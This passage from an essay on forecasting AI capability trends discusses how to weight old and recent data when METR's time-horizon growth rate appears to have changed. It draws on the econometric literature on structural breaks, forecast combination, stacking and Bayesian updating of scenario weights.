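It seems obvious that a forecaster who knows the break date should discard everything before it. Pesaran and Timmermann show that this can make the forecast worse. Old data bias the estimate, but they also make it less noisy. In a simple case with one predictor, the expected squared error of the forecast is

σ² + ω²(β₁ − β₂)²·v₁(v₁ + 2)/(v(v + 2)) + σ²/(v − 2)

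Here σ² is the variance of the noise, ω² is the variance of the predictor, and β₁ and β₂ are the predictor's effects before and after the break. The forecaster uses v observations, v₁ of them from before the break. The middle term is the squared bias, and the last is the error from estimating β on limited data.

Suppose σ and ω are both 1 and there are ten observations after the break. Adding five from before the break lowers the last term from 0.125 to 0.077 and raises the middle term from zero to 0.137 times the squared size of the break. The older data therefore help if the break is smaller than about 0.59. With 40 observations after the break, the limit drops to 0.43 because there is less noise to remove.

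These limits apply to a predictor that varies at random. When the predictor is time, old points reduce the noise more, but they also add more error if the trend has changed.

Real forecasters know neither the date nor the size of a break, so Pesaran and Timmermann also compared methods by simulation. They generated 5,000 series for each case, with 100 or 200 observations. The table gives squared forecast errors for 100 observations with a break halfway through, divided by the squared error from using all the data. The predictor's effect rises from 1 to 1.5 in the small break and from 1 to 2 in the large one.

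| Break | Only data after the estimated break date | Window chosen on held-back data | Equal average over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| small | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| large | 0.487 | 0.493 | 0.546 |

Averaging over windows works best for the small break, whose date is hard to estimate. For the large break, it works best to estimate the date and drop the data from before it. If there is no break, averaging makes the forecast 3% worse.

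The simulations had far more data than METR has. Their method for dating breaks required at least ten observations between breaks, and the 16 models in the refit are too few to split into two groups of ten.

*Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) explains why averaging forecasts across windows helps. It studies a series whose average step changes at some point, as the growth of log horizons might. A forecast from all the data uses steps from both before and after the change. Some shorter windows contain only steps from after it, so an equal average over windows is less biased than the longest window alone. The forecaster also doesn't need to know when the change happened.

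In one case, there are 100 observations and a break can occur just before the last ten. Averaging adds less than 1% of the noise variance to the squared error if no break occurred, and removes about 31% if the average step changed by one standard deviation of the noise. Averaging did better than estimating the break date for breaks of up to three quarters of a standard deviation, but worse for a break of one standard deviation.

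METR's break is probably small on this scale. In the refit, a new frontier model came out about every two months after the start of 2024. Over two months, METR's since-2019 and since-2024 rates differ by about 0.4 doublings. If the error in each measured horizon has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the difference between two successive horizons has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The break is then about half a standard deviation, which favours averaging across windows rather than dating the break. The comparison is rough, because the noise in Pesaran and Pick's series accumulates from step to step, while METR's measurement errors don't.

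Pesaran and Pick also forecast weekly returns on 20 stock index futures. Averaging over windows lowered the typical error by about 3% compared with using only the data after the last estimated break. Averaging was significantly more accurate for 40–45% of the indices and never significantly less accurate. The gain is modest, but stock returns are much noisier than time horizons.

### Equal weights and stacking

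Estimated weights often do worse in practice than equal weights, even though they should do better if averaging over windows works. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) reviews the explanations. The main one is that estimated weights are noisy, so with little data they can be further from the best weights than equal weights are. Breaks make this worse, because a method's past accuracy may no longer predict its future accuracy.

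Qian and colleagues warn that equal weights are not always safe. When the forecasts have different strengths, a blend can beat all of them. But when one forecast is already about as good as any blend, the task is to find it, and equal weights can do badly because the worse forecasts keep as much weight as the best one.

Choosing between fitting windows often looks like the second situation. If the since-2024 slope is right, the equal average of the two slopes stays too low by 1.1 doublings a year, however much evidence arrives. Qian and colleagues also found that the performance of equal weights changes when someone adds a poor or redundant forecast, which is easy to do by accident with fitting windows.

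Stacking is a way to estimate the weights from predictions. The forecaster chooses weights that add up to one and make

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ)

as large as possible. Here pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability density that window k's fit gave to the horizon of model i before seeing it. Stacking rewards a mixture for giving high probability to what happened, so it can find windows that complement each other.

Stacking tends to produce extreme weights when there are few AI models to test the fits on. The since-2024 fit predicted the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra more closely than the whole-record fit did. If both fits' predictions are equally spread out, stacking on these three models gives the since-2024 fit a weight of 1. A fourth model with a low time horizon could reduce that weight a lot. Three related models from one year of fast progress are too little evidence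 to rule out the longer window.

### The weight that minimises the error

A forecaster can also calculate how much the long window should contribute to an estimate of today's slope. Let w be its weight, so that the estimate is w·b_long + (1 − w)·b_short. Suppose the short window's slope is noisy but unbiased, while the long window's slope is biased by B. If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error is

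w²(V_long + B²) + (1 − w)²·V_short

where V_long and V_short are the variances of the two slopes. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = V_short / (V_short + V_long + B²)

Economists have used this idea since Bates and Granger introduced it in 1969. Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, give a version that works for any number of forecasts and allows for correlated errors. They add that estimated weights are not guaranteed to beat equal weights.

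METR's doubling times of 196.5 and 88.6 days correspond to slopes of 1.86 and 4.12 doublings a year. METR's published intervals suggest a standard error of about 0.17 for the first. METR gave none for the second, so 0.6 is a guess. It is about twice what METR's interval implies for the since-2023 slope. If the whole difference between the slopes is bias, B is 2.26, and

w = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.03 + 5.11) ≈ 0.07

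The whole record gets a weight of about 7%. The combined slope gives a doubling time of 92 days, which would move the crossing date, counted from Claude Opus 4.5, by only 17 days compared with the recent fit alone.

The errors aren't independent, because both windows include the recent models. Pesaran and Pick show that, for averages over overlapping windows, the covariance of the errors equals the variance of the longer window's error. The same holds for least-squares slopes if the noise is independent across models and has the same variance for each. Including this covariance lowers the weight only slightly, from about 7% to 6%.

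The other inputs affect the weights more. A standard error of 0.3 doublings a year for the recent slope gives the whole record a weight of 2%, and a standard error of 1 gives it 16%. With the slower since-2024 slope from the refit, which corresponds to a doubling time of 131 days, the weight rises to 29%. Only a standard error of about 2.3 would justify equal weights for METR's January slopes, and the recent fit would then be almost useless for estimating the current pace.

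The assumption about the break matters most. If there was no break, B is zero, and the same formula gives the whole record a weight of 93%. A forecaster who doubts the break should assign it a probability, as in the calculation with break dates. If they accept the break, the long window adds little to an estimate of the current slope, and they can justify giving it much more weight only if they expect the pace to fall back.

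### Saying what the future might look like

Most window methods do not allow for a future return to the old pace. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no break occurs during the forecast period, and note that otherwise the forecaster would have to consider what the new parameters might be. Lee and Seregina also exclude future breaks.

In a two-window mixture, weight on the whole record can represent the belief that growth may slow, but the slowdown then starts on the day the latest model was released. A mixture with a separate component for each possible future can start the slowdown later, as in *METR Time Horizons*.

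The example below starts from GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours in early September 2026 and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 110 days. The weights are illustrative. In the second component, the doubling time returns to 196.5 days, with equal probability on any day in the following two years. In the third, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Component | Weight | One-month threshold | 2,000-hour working year |
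|---|---|---|---|
| The fast pace continues | 45% | mid-April 2027 | mid-May 2028 |
| The old pace returns | 40% | mid-April to mid-October 2027 | mid-May 2028 to mid-September 2029 |
| Growth speeds up further | 15% | early April 2027 | early January 2028 |

The date of the return can matter as much as its probability. From 40 hours, the one-month threshold is about two doublings away, which take 227 days at the fast pace, so a return delays that crossing only if it happens within those 227 days. With these weights, the chance that a return comes early enough to delay the crossing is 12% for the one-month threshold and 34% for the working-year threshold.

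A forecaster who thinks growth already slowed in the summer of 2026 would get a much later date from the same 40% weight, so they should publish the distribution of return dates along with the weight.

If there is a 40% chance of a return to the old pace, spread evenly over two years, growth will be at that pace for an expected 20% of the time. To give the old slope half the weight in a two-year forecast, someone would have to be certain of a return on an evenly spread date, or believe there is a 50% chance that it has already happened.

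The dates don't account for measurement error. METR often finds that the mix of tasks shifts time horizon estimates by a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling, or 110 days at the fast pace. For the one-month threshold, this is far more than the gap between the dates implied by continued fast growth and by further acceleration.

### How much should one new model change?

When a new model arrives, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability density that its component gave to the measured horizon, and rescales the weights to add up to one:

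new wₖ ∝ wₖ·pₖ(y)

With two components, only the ratio of the densities matters. Suppose both predictions are normal on the log scale with the same standard deviation s, and the measured horizon misses them by e₁ and e₂ doublings. The odds on the second component are then multiplied by

exp((e₁² − e₂²) / (2s²))

If we read METR's factor of two as a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about half a doubling. The starting model has a similar error, and combining the two gives an s of about 0.7 doublings.

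Suppose a forecaster gave the whole-record and since-2024 fits 50% each after Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days later, and its horizon was 0.80 doublings above the whole-record forecast and 0.35 above the since-2024 forecast. This result multiplies the odds on the since-2024 fit by 1.7, which raises its weight to 63%. Even this change is probably too large, because Opus 4.6's measurement was noisier than usual.

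Astra, a later model, is more informative. Its reported time horizon of 40 hours is 1.47 doublings above the whole-record forecast and 0.29 below the recent one. If we start again from equal weights, this result raises the odds in favor of the recent fit by a factor of about 8, which gives that fit a weight of 89%. If we set s to 1 to allow for the change of tasks and the second-hand figure, the weight rises from 50% to only 74%.

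The forecaster shouldn't multiply the factors for Opus 4.6 and Astra. Both forecasts start from Opus 4.5, so an error in its horizon would count twice. One way to avoid this is to update on all the new models together and include the error their forecasts share.

New models are also weaker evidence about a future slowdown than these numbers suggest. "The fast pace continues" and "the old pace returns in 2027" imply the same forecast for September 2026, so Astra can't change their relative weights and is evidence only against an earlier return. Suppose a forecaster in November 2025 gave a 40% chance that the old pace would return within two years, with every date equally likely. If nine months of data clearly ruled out a return so far, that chance would fall to 29%. Real measurements would lower it less, because a recent slowdown wouldn't be visible yet.

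### Judgement dressed as statistics

Someone may object that all these weights are judgements presented as statistics. The 7% comes from a formula, but one of its inputs is a guess, and another assumes that the break is real. The weights on break dates depend on a prior. The 40% chance of a return wasn't estimated from any dataset. A forecast that combines these numbers and reports a median to the nearest month looks much more objective than it is.

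The usual reply is that choosing a single window is also a judgement about weights. It gives that window a weight of 1 and every other window zero, which is a strong claim about which growth rate will hold. With a mixture, readers can at least see what weights the forecaster chose.

This reply shows that everyone uses weights, but not that any particular weights are good. The objection is right about precision, which is another reason to publish the forecast for a range of weights.

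A weight of zero is harder to defend than a rough guess. Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight by the new evidence, so a window given zero weight stays at zero however well it predicts the next models.
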